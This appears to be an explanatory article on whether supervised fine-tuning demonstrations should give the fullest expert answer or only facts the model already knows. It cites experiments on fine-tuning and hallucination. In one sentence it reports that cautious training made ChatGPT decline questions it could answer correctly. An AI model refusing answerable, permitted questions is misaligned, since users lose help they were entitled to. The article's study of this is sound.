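# Expert answers or answers the model could know: choosing demonstrations for fine-tuning language models

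## What a demonstration teaches and two standards for writing one

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers build one in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text, and in doing so it learns grammar, styles of writing and many facts. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) observes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question may answer it, ask a series of further questions, or remark that the question is an important one. All of these are natural ways for a text to continue.

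Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step after pretraining and teaches a next-token predictor to follow instructions, according to Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on this part of training. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an answer, and train the model on them until it tends to reproduce the answers. People write some of the answers, and other models write the rest. Either way, the writer must decide which facts to include. The obvious policy is to give the best and fullest answer available. Another is to include only facts that the model being trained could already recall, and there are serious arguments for it.

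### How SFT acts on an answer

The arithmetic is nearly that of pretraining. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, SFT keeps the same loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) but masks the prompt, so that the model learns to produce responses and not queries. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

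At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to the token the writer used, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.6 adds about 0.5 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. It pushes up each token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the push is strongest for the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

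The formula does not refer to truth or distinguish between the reasons a token might be unlikely. Training raises the token's probability after that prompt whether the writer chose an unusual phrase, the claim is false, or the claim is true but new to the model. Goldberg mentions the familiar complaint that this objective penalizes a model for wording an equally good answer differently. He does not find the complaint very convincing, since SFT works well in practice, and worries instead about facts.

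A demonstration teaches more than its content. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes factual examples as carrying two intertwined signals: they show the model how to answer, and they also require it to produce particular claims. For example, a prompt might ask who some minor nineteenth-century chemist was, and the answer might give a birth year, a university and a discovery in one assured paragraph. The model learns the birth year, which is useful only for questions about that chemist. It also learns to respond with an assured paragraph containing a birth year, and that lesson applies to every obscure person users ask about.

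Developers mainly want the second kind of lesson. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) supports the view that models get their facts mostly from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. But the loss doesn't let a writer teach one kind of lesson without the other, because the model learns when to answer, how much detail to give and how confident to sound from the same tokens that state the facts.

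### Against the world or against the model

An expert demonstration is a correct answer that draws on everything the writer knows or can look up, regardless of what the model being trained can recall. A matched demonstration is an answer whose factual claims all fall within that model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can already recall from its weights without a document or a search.

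Becker and colleagues, who call matched demonstrations "knowledge-aligned", define the second standard exactly. They break an answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. They keep the factual, procedural and structural claims, but drop any that the prompt already supplies, since the model need not recall those. The answer is matched if and only if the base model knows every remaining claim. In set notation, this is C ⊆ K, where C is the set of remaining claims and K is the model's parametric knowledge. Similarly, an expert answer is true if and only if C ⊆ W, where W is knowledge of the real world.

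Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a base model's training text often said that Einstein failed mathematics at school and never corrected the story, so the model repeats it whenever anyone asks. A demonstration that tells the story is matched but false, while one that corrects it is true but unmatched. Becker and colleagues explicitly allow that K may contain false beliefs, and they separate whether evidence supports a claim from whether the model knows it. This use of "know" is slightly odd, since in ordinary speech nobody can know a falsehood, so it helps to read "the model knows the claim" as "the model reliably holds the claim".

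The same distinction separates two kinds of error. Repeating the Einstein story is a mistake but not a fabrication, if fabrication means stating as fact something the model has no knowledge to support. A model that correctly guesses the chemist's birth year has still fabricated it. The usual word in this literature is hallucination, which Becker and colleagues define as output that falls outside real-world knowledge. Their definition therefore includes the Einstein story but not the lucky guess. A writer who aims at matched answers will normally want them to be true as well, which means staying in the overlap of K and W. The writer then has to check both that an answer is true and that the model could know it, because neither is evidence of the other.

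The sharp line around K is a simplification. As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, a real model may be only moderately confident in a claim, know part of it, or recall it under one phrasing of the question but not another. Treating knowledge as a yes-or-no property makes the argument easier to follow, and the argument still holds if "knows" means "knows well enough".

### Schulman's two films and the four cases

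John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known examples of this argument in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he asked his audience to picture a model's knowledge as a graph of facts inside the network, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads the graph and outputs tokens. If the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the graph already holds that fact, the model learns the behavior of looking up what it has and outputting it, but nothing new about films.

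Now suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", but the model's pretraining text all dates from before the film. The answer is correct, so it meets the expert standard. But the graph has no entry for the function to read, so on Schulman's account the model learns to produce an answer whether or not it has one.

The graph is a simplification. Fine-tuning commonly changes the same weights that store the facts, so it may also add "Solo" to the graph. Goldberg acknowledges that when the model does not know the answer, training may simply make it memorize the question and answer. He considers this harmless but of little use, because the model is meant to learn to handle questions that are not in the training data. If the model generalizes instead, it learns to make up answers.

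Schulman's examples both assert a fact. An answer can also abstain, saying that the model does not know, and that gives four cases.

| | The answer asserts the fact | The answer says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the fact** | Teaches the model to recall what it knows and state it | Teaches the model to withhold what it knows |
| **The model does not know the fact** | Teaches this one fact at best, and otherwise teaches fabrication | Teaches the model to admit ignorance, provided it connects the answer with its own lack of knowledge |

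The proviso in the last cell matters because a model trained on a handful of abstentions might learn to say "I don't know" when it does not know, or it might learn a cruder rule that fits the same examples. Goldberg gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people, and calls this a very weak proxy for the behavior anyone wants. A model can learn the right rule only if something inside it differs between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. Schulman thought that there was such a difference, at least for simple questions, where models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer.

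The cell above it describes the opposite of the Han Solo case. If the writer had answered the Star Wars question with "I don't know", perhaps out of caution, the model would have learned to withhold a fact it had. OpenAI listed a version of this problem among ChatGPT's limitations when it released the system in November 2022, saying that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it can answer correctly.

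A long answer seldom fits in a single cell of the table. The paragraph about the chemist might contain a university that the model knows and a birth year that it does not, so the table applies to each claim separately. A partial abstention ("he taught at Leipzig, but I don't know when he was born") can therefore be right where neither a full answer nor a refusal would be. This is hard for the writer, who chooses the column but not the row, which depends on the model's earlier training. The Decoder reports Schulman's point that the people who write and grade demonstrations usually do not know what the network knows.

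### Whose ignorance "I don't know" reports

A demonstration is a kind of script that one party writes and another delivers. Most sentences, such as "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain," are equally true whoever says them. But "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so a sentence containing it can be true of the writer and false of the model.

Suppose a writer who knows the title of the Han Solo film writes, "I don't know what that film was called." This is false of the writer, but the user will read it as coming from the model, and it is true of the model exactly when the model cannot recall the title. Conversely, a writer who has never heard of some medieval poet may honestly write "I don't know", but the same answer is false coming from a model that was trained on far more text than any person could read and can recall the poet's dates and three of the poems.

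So an abstention has to reflect what the model itself doesn't know. Askell and colleagues (2021) argued in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI system should be honest about its own level of knowledge, and that imitating the responses expected from a humble and honest expert is not enough. Experts express uncertainty where their own knowledge has gaps, so a model that copies them will express uncertainty about the wrong things. OpenAI made the point about answers in general in its list of limitations, where it wrote that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows.

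Writers can sometimes work out whether a model could know an answer without having to examine the model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), a collection of dialogues written by volunteers, includes guidelines against supplying information the assistant can't access, such as the current weather. But writers can't tell by reasoning alone whether a particular model retained the title of a particular film.

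So even writers who follow the expert standard strictly, caring only about truth, need to know what the model knows when they express uncertainty in the first person. "I am not sure of the date" is a claim about the model, so they can't verify it from their own expertise, as they could "historians disagree about the date."

A writer who knows the answer to a question can honestly script "I don't know" for a model that doesn't, just as a novelist can honestly write an ignorant character. But a user who asks for the title of the film still doesn't get it. The writer knew the title and withheld it, even though the model is withholding nothing.

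### Where the conflict arises

Many prompts raise none of these difficulties. Goldberg distinguishes three ways of using a language model. In text-grounded use, the prompt supplies a text and the answer should rest entirely on it, as when the user asks for a summary of an article, a translation into Spanish, a list of the chemicals a text mentions, or the population of Israel according to a passage. In knowledge-seeking use, the user wants a truthful answer from the model's own knowledge, as with "What are common causes of flu". In creative use, the user asks for something like a story. Goldberg's argument against relying on demonstrations alone concerns knowledge-seeking use.

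This follows from the definition of a matched answer. If the prompt contains the article, the claims in a faithful summary come from the prompt, so they are not in the set C. However skilled the writer is at summarizing, the summary will not require the model to supply a fact it doesn't know. A story about an invented village makes few claims about the world.

The three kinds of prompt are not cleanly separated. Becker and colleagues point out that writing a haiku requires knowing the form's three lines and syllable count, even though these rules aren't stated in the poem. They count such implicit requirements among the claims a model must know. A summary can also require outside knowledge if the writer adds background that the article did not contain. It is therefore safer to ask where the model is supposed to get each claim than to sort prompts into kinds and treat two of the kinds as harmless.

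For claims that must come from the model's memory, both standards have drawbacks. If the writer includes everything true and relevant, some answers will contain facts the model never learned, and those answers can train it to state things it has no knowledge to support. Limiting answers to what the model has learned leaves out true facts that users would want. It also ties the answers to one model, because the next will have learned different things. The writer must usually choose without knowing exactly what the model has learned.

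## How correct expert answers can teach a model to make things up

A completely accurate answer can still train a model to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* lists the AI researcher Leo Gao, writing in 2021, among those who had conjectured this. Schulman's version of the argument relies on picturing a graph of facts inside the network, while Gao's needs only the training objective and a writer who knows something the model doesn't.

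### Imitating a better-informed writer

Let x be the writer's answer to a question, and let h be a piece of information that the writer has and the model lacks. The writer consults h and produces x with probability P(x | h). The model can't consult h, so the best it can do is to consider every value h might have and weight each by how likely it seems:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

This is the usual rule for averaging over an unknown. If P(h) reflects everything the model can infer about h, this distribution over answers gives the lowest expected loss, so SFT pushes the model toward it.

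One way to draw an answer from P(x) is to pick a value of h at random according to P(h), then write what a person who had seen that value would write. This gives the same answers in the same proportions as drawing from P(x) directly. A perfect imitator therefore behaves as if it had guessed the missing information and then written with the confidence of someone who had looked it up.

Suppose a writer answers questions about bridges and always names the opening year, as in "The bridge opened in 1932." Here h is the year. Suppose also that, for obscure bridges, the model gives the true year a probability of 25 percent and spreads the other 75 percent over wrong years. Because the writer knows the year and always states it, P(x | h) is 1 for the sentence that names year h and 0 for every other. The sum then gives the true sentence a probability of 25 percent, so the imitator names a wrong year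 75 percent of the time on these questions. It does so without adding "probably" or "around", because the writer never used those words.

Admitting ignorance would make the model worse at imitating the writer. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", the probability of the writer's actual sentence would drop from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, and the loss on it would rise from about 1.39 to 2.08. Nothing would offset that increase, since this writer never says "I don't know".

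In one sense the imitator is perfectly calibrated, because sentences to which it gives a probability of 25 percent are true 25 percent of the time. But its uncertainty lies in how it spreads probability over all the sentences it might have written, and the user sees only one of them.

Gao's argument also covers writers who sometimes express doubt. If the bridge expert hesitates over one bridge in fifty, the model learns to hesitate about that often, although it should hesitate far more. A gap in ability has the same effect as a gap in information. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that imitates this person on the same sums will seldom use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

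If a prompt included everything the writer knows, the model would have nothing to guess. Gao considered this impractical because people rely on so much knowledge that they never state, and because when the developer forgets to include something, the model guesses without giving any sign of it.

This derivation describes an ideal imitator answering new questions. A real model may memorize the years in its training data and learn little else, or its training may end before it copies the writer that closely. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

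### Better demonstrations and worse biographies

In *FLAME*, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in long answers. Their pilot study used the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a single task, writing biographies. The base model wrote one set of biographies of 500 people from memory and another using passages retrieved by a search tool. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then had both copies write biographies of 183 people. They scored the results with FActScore, the percentage of claims in an answer that evidence supports.

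Retrieval made the base model much more accurate, raising its score from 39.1 to 55.4. By the expert standard, the retrieval-aided biographies were therefore the better demonstrations. Yet the copy trained on them scored 35.7, while the copy trained on the model's unaided biographies scored 37.9. The two copies made almost the same number of correct claims per biography (13.5 and 13.4), but the copy trained on the retrieval-aided biographies made more wrong ones (23.7 compared with 21.8).

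A gap of 2.2 points on 183 biographies is not large, and the demonstrations were far from perfect, since even with retrieval the model made about 16 wrong claims per biography. A second experiment makes the pilot more convincing. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. Favoring the retrieval-aided biography over the unaided one pushed the model harder toward answers it could not have written by itself, and this did much more damage. FActScore fell to 23.5 and wrong claims rose to 34.9 per biography. When both answers came from the model's own memory and the one with the higher FActScore was favored, the score rose to 41.6.

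Lin and colleagues then moved to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and general instructions. They took 3,200 instructions from the OpenAssistant collection, each with the best answer a volunteer had written, and compared three sets of demonstrations. The first kept all the human answers. The second replaced them with answers from the base model, prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. The third, a mixed set, used the model's answers only for instructions that called for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and kept the human answers for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

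| Demonstrations | FActScore, biographies | Correct / wrong claims per biography | FActScore, factual Alpaca Eval prompts | FActScore, FAVA prompts | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| Self-generated | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 48.1 |
| Mixed | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 51.2 |

The win rate is the percentage of the 805 instructions in the Alpaca Eval benchmark on which an automated judge preferred the model to the one fine-tuned on human demonstrations. That baseline scores 50 by definition. Self-generated answers made the model more accurate about people and slightly less helpful. The mixed set kept the accuracy without the loss of helpfulness. Sorting the instructions mattered, since FActScore was 48.4 and the win rate only 47.6 when the team combined both kinds of answers for every instruction.

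When trained on the human answers, the model made about 8.5 more claims per biography than when trained on the mixed set. The number of wrong claims rose by 7.3, so most of the added detail was false. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned to give as much detail as an expert without gaining the expert's knowledge.

The length of the answers complicates the comparison. With five sample biographies in its prompt, the base model scored 53.1 but made only about 29 claims per biography. The fine-tuned models made between 39 and 48, so all of them made more claims on subjects where their knowledge was weak. The usual FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, but Lin and colleagues removed that penalty, which makes it easier for short answers to score well. The human answers also did no harm on FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts. The evidence for the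 effect is good for biographies and patchy elsewhere. In 2026 researchers retested FLAME, and others varied the share of known claims in the demonstrations directly.

Lin and colleagues also applied their approach to the stage after SFT, adding preference pairs that rewarded accuracy. The complete procedure scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure, and had a win rate of 51.2 against it. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, whom few texts mention, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-trained model wrote a shorter one.

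### Slow learning and early stopping

Biographies mix known and unknown claims, and the mix is hard to control. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* avoids this by using questions with one short answer, such as where a town is or who founded a company. The team put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the models trained on them on other questions.

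The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the training set made little difference to accuracy. The unknown facts lowered accuracy later, as the model memorized them. When the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the early stopping point to 25.8 percent after 50 epochs. On questions the base model had answered reliably, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

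A simple linear formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

Memorizing unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set lowers the model's accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while memorizing the same number of known facts raises it by about 0.7.

Two other results also suggest that the model learned a habit. The damage spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at naming who founded something. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without grounds for them. When they replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 56 to 59 percent of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 percent however long training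 went on.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When their fine-tuned models were given unfamiliar questions, the responses mimicked the answers paired with such questions in training. If that is right, the demonstrations a model can't support from its own knowledge determine how it responds when it doesn't know an answer.

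### The InstructGPT result

An early success of SFT seems to contradict this account. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its base model at the time, on demonstrations from contractors, and then trained it further on human rankings of its answers. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 17.2 percent for InstructGPT and 7.8 percent for the model that had gone through SFT alone. If expert demonstrations teach fabrication, the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations should not have had the lowest rate.

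But the test covered only tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, which Ouyang and colleagues call closed-domain tasks. These are text-grounded tasks in Goldberg's sense, so the contractor's h is in the prompt, and by Gao's argument we should expect no fabrication. The demonstrations taught the model to stay within the text it was given, which GPT-3 often failed to do.

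Only a minority of prompts were of this sort. Of the requests OpenAI's customers submitted, 4.2 percent asked for a summary and 2.6 percent asked a question about a supplied text, while 12.4 percent were open questions that the model had to answer from memory.

OpenAI's other measure of truthfulness, the TruthfulQA benchmark, does require the model to answer from memory. The SFT model scored 0.206 on it, slightly below GPT-3's 0.224, and InstructGPT scored 0.413. So the large improvement from SFT disappeared once the facts were no longer in the prompt. This is weak support for Gao because TruthfulQA mostly asks about popular misconceptions. A model that repeats one is not inventing an answer but repeating a mistake it learned in pretraining, like the story about Einstein's mathematics. The team acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the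 two tests capture only a small part of what truthfulness means. Neither test measures how often SFT led the model to invent an answer to an open question.

InstructGPT is also a reason not to count on early stopping, because the best stopping point for helpfulness may come well after the best one for facts. Judging by the loss on examples held back from training, the SFT models began to overfit after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 because human raters preferred the results.

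### A habit of guessing or damage to stored facts

Gekhman, the first author of the PaLM study, later co-wrote a paper that explains the study's results differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones, which they call factual forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

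They first repeated the earlier experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The training set had 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known well rose to 93 percent in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the team trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96 percent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points.

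Learning where one town is might make a model forget where another is for any of three reasons. If the model has learned a general habit of guessing, any unfamiliar fact should do the same harm, regardless of subject. If the model is running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way, the harm should depend on how similar those representations are.

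To separate these possibilities, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. With the same number of facts about random codes, the drop was about 4 points.

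The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. Before any training, they measured how close each type of name was to real cities in the base model's internal representations. After training on 10,000 new facts, the losses followed the same order as this closeness, with the intermediate names in between.

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
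|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The proposed mechanism treats the network as a memory that pairs a vector k for each subject with a vector u for each answer. When the model takes a small training step on a new fact with the answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by

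η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The middle factor is the push toward the new answer, and the last factor determines how much of that push reaches the old fact. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code in place of Bergadena would give the same push, but less of it would reach Milan because the code's vector has little in common with Milan's. The model forgets Milan's country when these shifts together outweigh its original confidence.

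Consistent with that last point, the team also found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy on facts it had learned less securely, falling from about 64 to 43 percent. But the formula explains the order of the results better than their size. Random codes did very little damage even though their similarity to real cities was still 0.45. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative because it rests on idealizations and so predicts which cases will be worse but not by how much.

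The experiment rules out a simple shortage of capacity, since a million random codes used plenty of it. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit. A model could learn to guess when it sees something like a place name but not when it sees a code, and that habit would also weaken gradually as the names became stranger. It is also unclear how overlap between subjects would explain the earlier finding that facts about locations harmed answers about founders, and the experiments with invented names used only one kind of question.

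The bigger limitation is that the team scored only facts the model already knew, so they could not observe what it does when asked about something it never knew, which is Gao's concern. A model might keep every fact it had and still confidently name an opening year for a bridge it had never come across. The two accounts largely explain different errors, and both could be true of the same model.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data from a collection called Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1 percent to a peak of 86.9 percent after three epochs, then fell to 79.5 percent after five, or six fewer correct answers out of 229 than at the start. Forgetting on this scale would matter little to most developers, especially if they stopped training at the peak.

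### What follows for the choice of demonstrations

If the main problem is a habit of guessing, then how the demonstrations handle questions the model can't answer matters most. Each confident answer to such a question trains the model to state guesses as facts, whether the question is about Milan or a random code. The writer should either leave out the claim or have the model say that it doesn't know.

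On this account, dropping every unfamiliar question would not be enough, and a matched set also needs some honest abstentions. If every demonstration confidently states a fact the model knows, the model could learn either to say what it recalls or to always give an answer. The data would not show which rule to follow when it recalls nothing.

Early stopping may not help here either. It worked in the experiments with short answers because the model had not yet memorized the new facts. But a model can learn to sound as confident as an expert long before it learns the expert's facts. Those experiments would not have detected this, because their standard training data never included "I don't know" as an answer.

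If the main problem is interference, new facts do harm only to the extent that the model learns them and they resemble what it has already learned. A few unfamiliar claims scattered through thousands of demonstrations should do little harm, while a large set of facts about minor Italian towns could damage what the model has learned about major ones. Experts could then write their answers without leaving anything out, as long as developers stopped training early or used a method that protects stored facts, such as the one Kaplan and colleagues propose.

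Restricting demonstrations to the most familiar facts has a drawback on this account too. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on facts the model knew very well, its accuracy on facts it could barely recall fell from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent. In the PaLM experiment, training on facts the model got right only some of the time likewise gave the best test accuracy, 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for facts it always got right. So even a developer who wants matched demonstrations should include facts the model knows imperfectly.

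## What is lost when answers are limited to what the model knows

A volunteer for the OpenAssistant collection answered the prompt "what is dark matter" by describing it as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field. The volunteer added that, if it exists, it makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the known universe. Becker and colleagues cut this answer down to what the base version of Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, could recall, which removed the 85 percent figure and left only the description.

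Dark matter makes up 85 percent of the universe's matter, but the team removed this correct figure from the answer because the model gave 27 percent all ten times they asked. That is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The shortened answer still shows a model how to explain a term, but it no longer contains a number.

Some cuts replace a fact with something vaguer. One user asked how much wood a woodchuck would chuck, and the volunteer answered one pound, reasoning that the animal eats up to a pound of vegetation a day. The model didn't know that figure, so the answer in the matched version is "a modest amount". Other cuts remove the whole answer. A user quoted some lyrics and asked for the song, and the volunteer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model named "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten attempts. Nothing useful remained without the song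 and the band, so the matched version is a one-line refusal for lack of information.

The base model was consistently wrong about the song rather than merely missing its name, and matching does not correct that error. The expert answer would have pushed the model toward naming the Beatles, while the matched answer teaches it at best to omit the claim. Taking demonstrations from the model's own output, as in FLAME, is riskier because a self-written answer could credit U2, and SFT would then reinforce the mistake. Becker and colleagues only removed claims from human-written answers, so a false claim could remain only if the writer and the model made the same error.

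This loss may be smaller than it looks. Becker and colleagues argue that models learn new facts reliably only from extensive evidence, and that the SFT stage is too small to provide it. If so, the model might still have answered U2 after training on one correct answer about "Dear Prudence".

### How Recall Rewrite decides what to cut

Becker and colleagues call their method Recall Rewrite. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, splits each human answer into claims and always keeps those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. For every other claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5-mini classifies each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated to it.

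A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that entails it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. One entailing answer is not enough because the wording of the question might have given it away. Some contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have several right answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

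The team applied this to 3,467 OpenAssistant answers and removed 8,199 of the 39,853 claims that needed knowledge, or about 21 percent. Apart from the 302 that became refusals, the median answer kept 97 percent of its characters, and more than a third lost no claims.

The method removed some claims that the model knew. One volunteer wrote that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but it answered three questions with the wrong city, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed. At least six of the ten answers supported 392 of the removed claims. Another 1,575 claims failed because too few answers clearly entailed them, although none contradicted them.

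The refusals include odder mistakes. A user who had eaten no food that day asked whether they had eaten any pizza, given that all pizzas are food. GPT-5-mini removed no claims from the volunteer's answer but still replaced it with a refusal. It did this in seven cases, and in 114 of the 302 refusals the answer had lost at most a quarter of its factual claims. Nearly a third of the refusals replaced answers containing code.

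### Half the true claims and a fifth of the false ones

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and on several matched versions. They had each copy write 500 biographies and 500 descriptions from WildHalu, a benchmark of real-world entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. In the table, a supported claim is one that evidence confirmed, and the percentages leave out refusals.

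| Demonstrations | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 (36.0%) | 2 | 8,059 (76.6%) |
| Self-generated (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 (34.0%) | 6 | 7,882 (73.0%) |
| Self-generated, then fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 (42.3%) | 1 | 7,842 (80.1%) |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 (56.2%) | 55 | 6,157 (84.2%) |

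Recall Rewrite raised the supported share of claims in biographies from 36.0 to 56.2 percent, but it also halved the number of supported claims. The same figures imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does relative to the benefit of a true one.

The model mostly refused when it had little accurate information to give. It declined to write biographies of 252 people. The model trained on human answers attempted 248 of these, and in 224 of them fewer than 40 percent of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent contest. Only one of the 248 biographies, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right.

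The matched model's refusals were less often warranted on WildHalu, where the entities are more familiar. The model trained on human answers was mostly wrong about 31 of the 55 entities that the matched model refused to describe, but mostly right about eight. One of the eight was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model trained on human answers made 21 claims about it, all true.

When the matched model did answer, it also gave less detail. On biographies that both models wrote, it made an average of 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, compared with 14.7 and 15.6 for the other model. On WildHalu, the figures were 13.8 and 2.6, compared with 17.1 and 4.5. Matching therefore removed 3.3 true claims from each WildHalu description but only 1.9 false ones. When a model already knows a subject fairly well, it makes fewer errors to begin with, so caution removes more true claims for each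 false one it prevents.

FActScore hides much of this loss because Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. On biographies, the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but if refusals counted as zero, the matched model would score about 26 and the other about 33. On WildHalu, the reported rise from 74.4 to 84.1 would become a slight fall, from about 74 to 73. Zero is a harsh score for an honest refusal and 100 is a generous one, but the order of the two models depends on the choice. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as better factual writing at equal coverage.

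The retest of FLAME in the table's second row did not reproduce the modest gain that Lin and colleagues reported. The model trained on self-generated demonstrations was slightly less accurate on both tests than the model trained on human ones. In the fact-checked row, the team removed the self-generated claims that Wikipedia did not support, and accuracy rose above that of the model trained on human answers. This suggests that fabrication was the problem, since a base model can make up claims while writing demonstrations, and its answers then don't match what it knows. Fabrication may matter more for a model with 4 billion parameters than for the 70-billion-parameter model in the main FLAME experiment, although the retest did not vary size.

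### Varying the share of known claims

These comparisons change several things at once, including the length of the training answers and the number of refusals among them. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three more training sets from the same prompts. Each had 1,777 ordinary answers and the same 302 refusals. In the first set, all the factual claims in the answers were known to the model; in the second, half were; in the third, none were.

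| Known claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 (51.8%) | 97 | 5,418 (84.7%) |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 (39.5%) | 45 | 5,806 (78.7%) |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 (39.1%) | 22 | 4,458 (79.0%) |

The matched set gave the highest accuracy. The other two scored almost the same as each other, even though one had half as many unknown claims as the other. In the PaLM experiment with short answers, by contrast, the damage grew steadily as the model learned more unknown facts.

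The refusals may explain why. All three models were trained on 302 examples of refusing, yet on biographies one refused 214 times and the others 13 and 4. The model can learn to connect refusing with not knowing when every other answer stays within its knowledge, but confident answers about things it doesn't know break that connection. This fits the view that SFT teaches a habit of guessing better than it fits the view that new facts overwrite old ones, since forgetting would not obviously stop a model from refusing.

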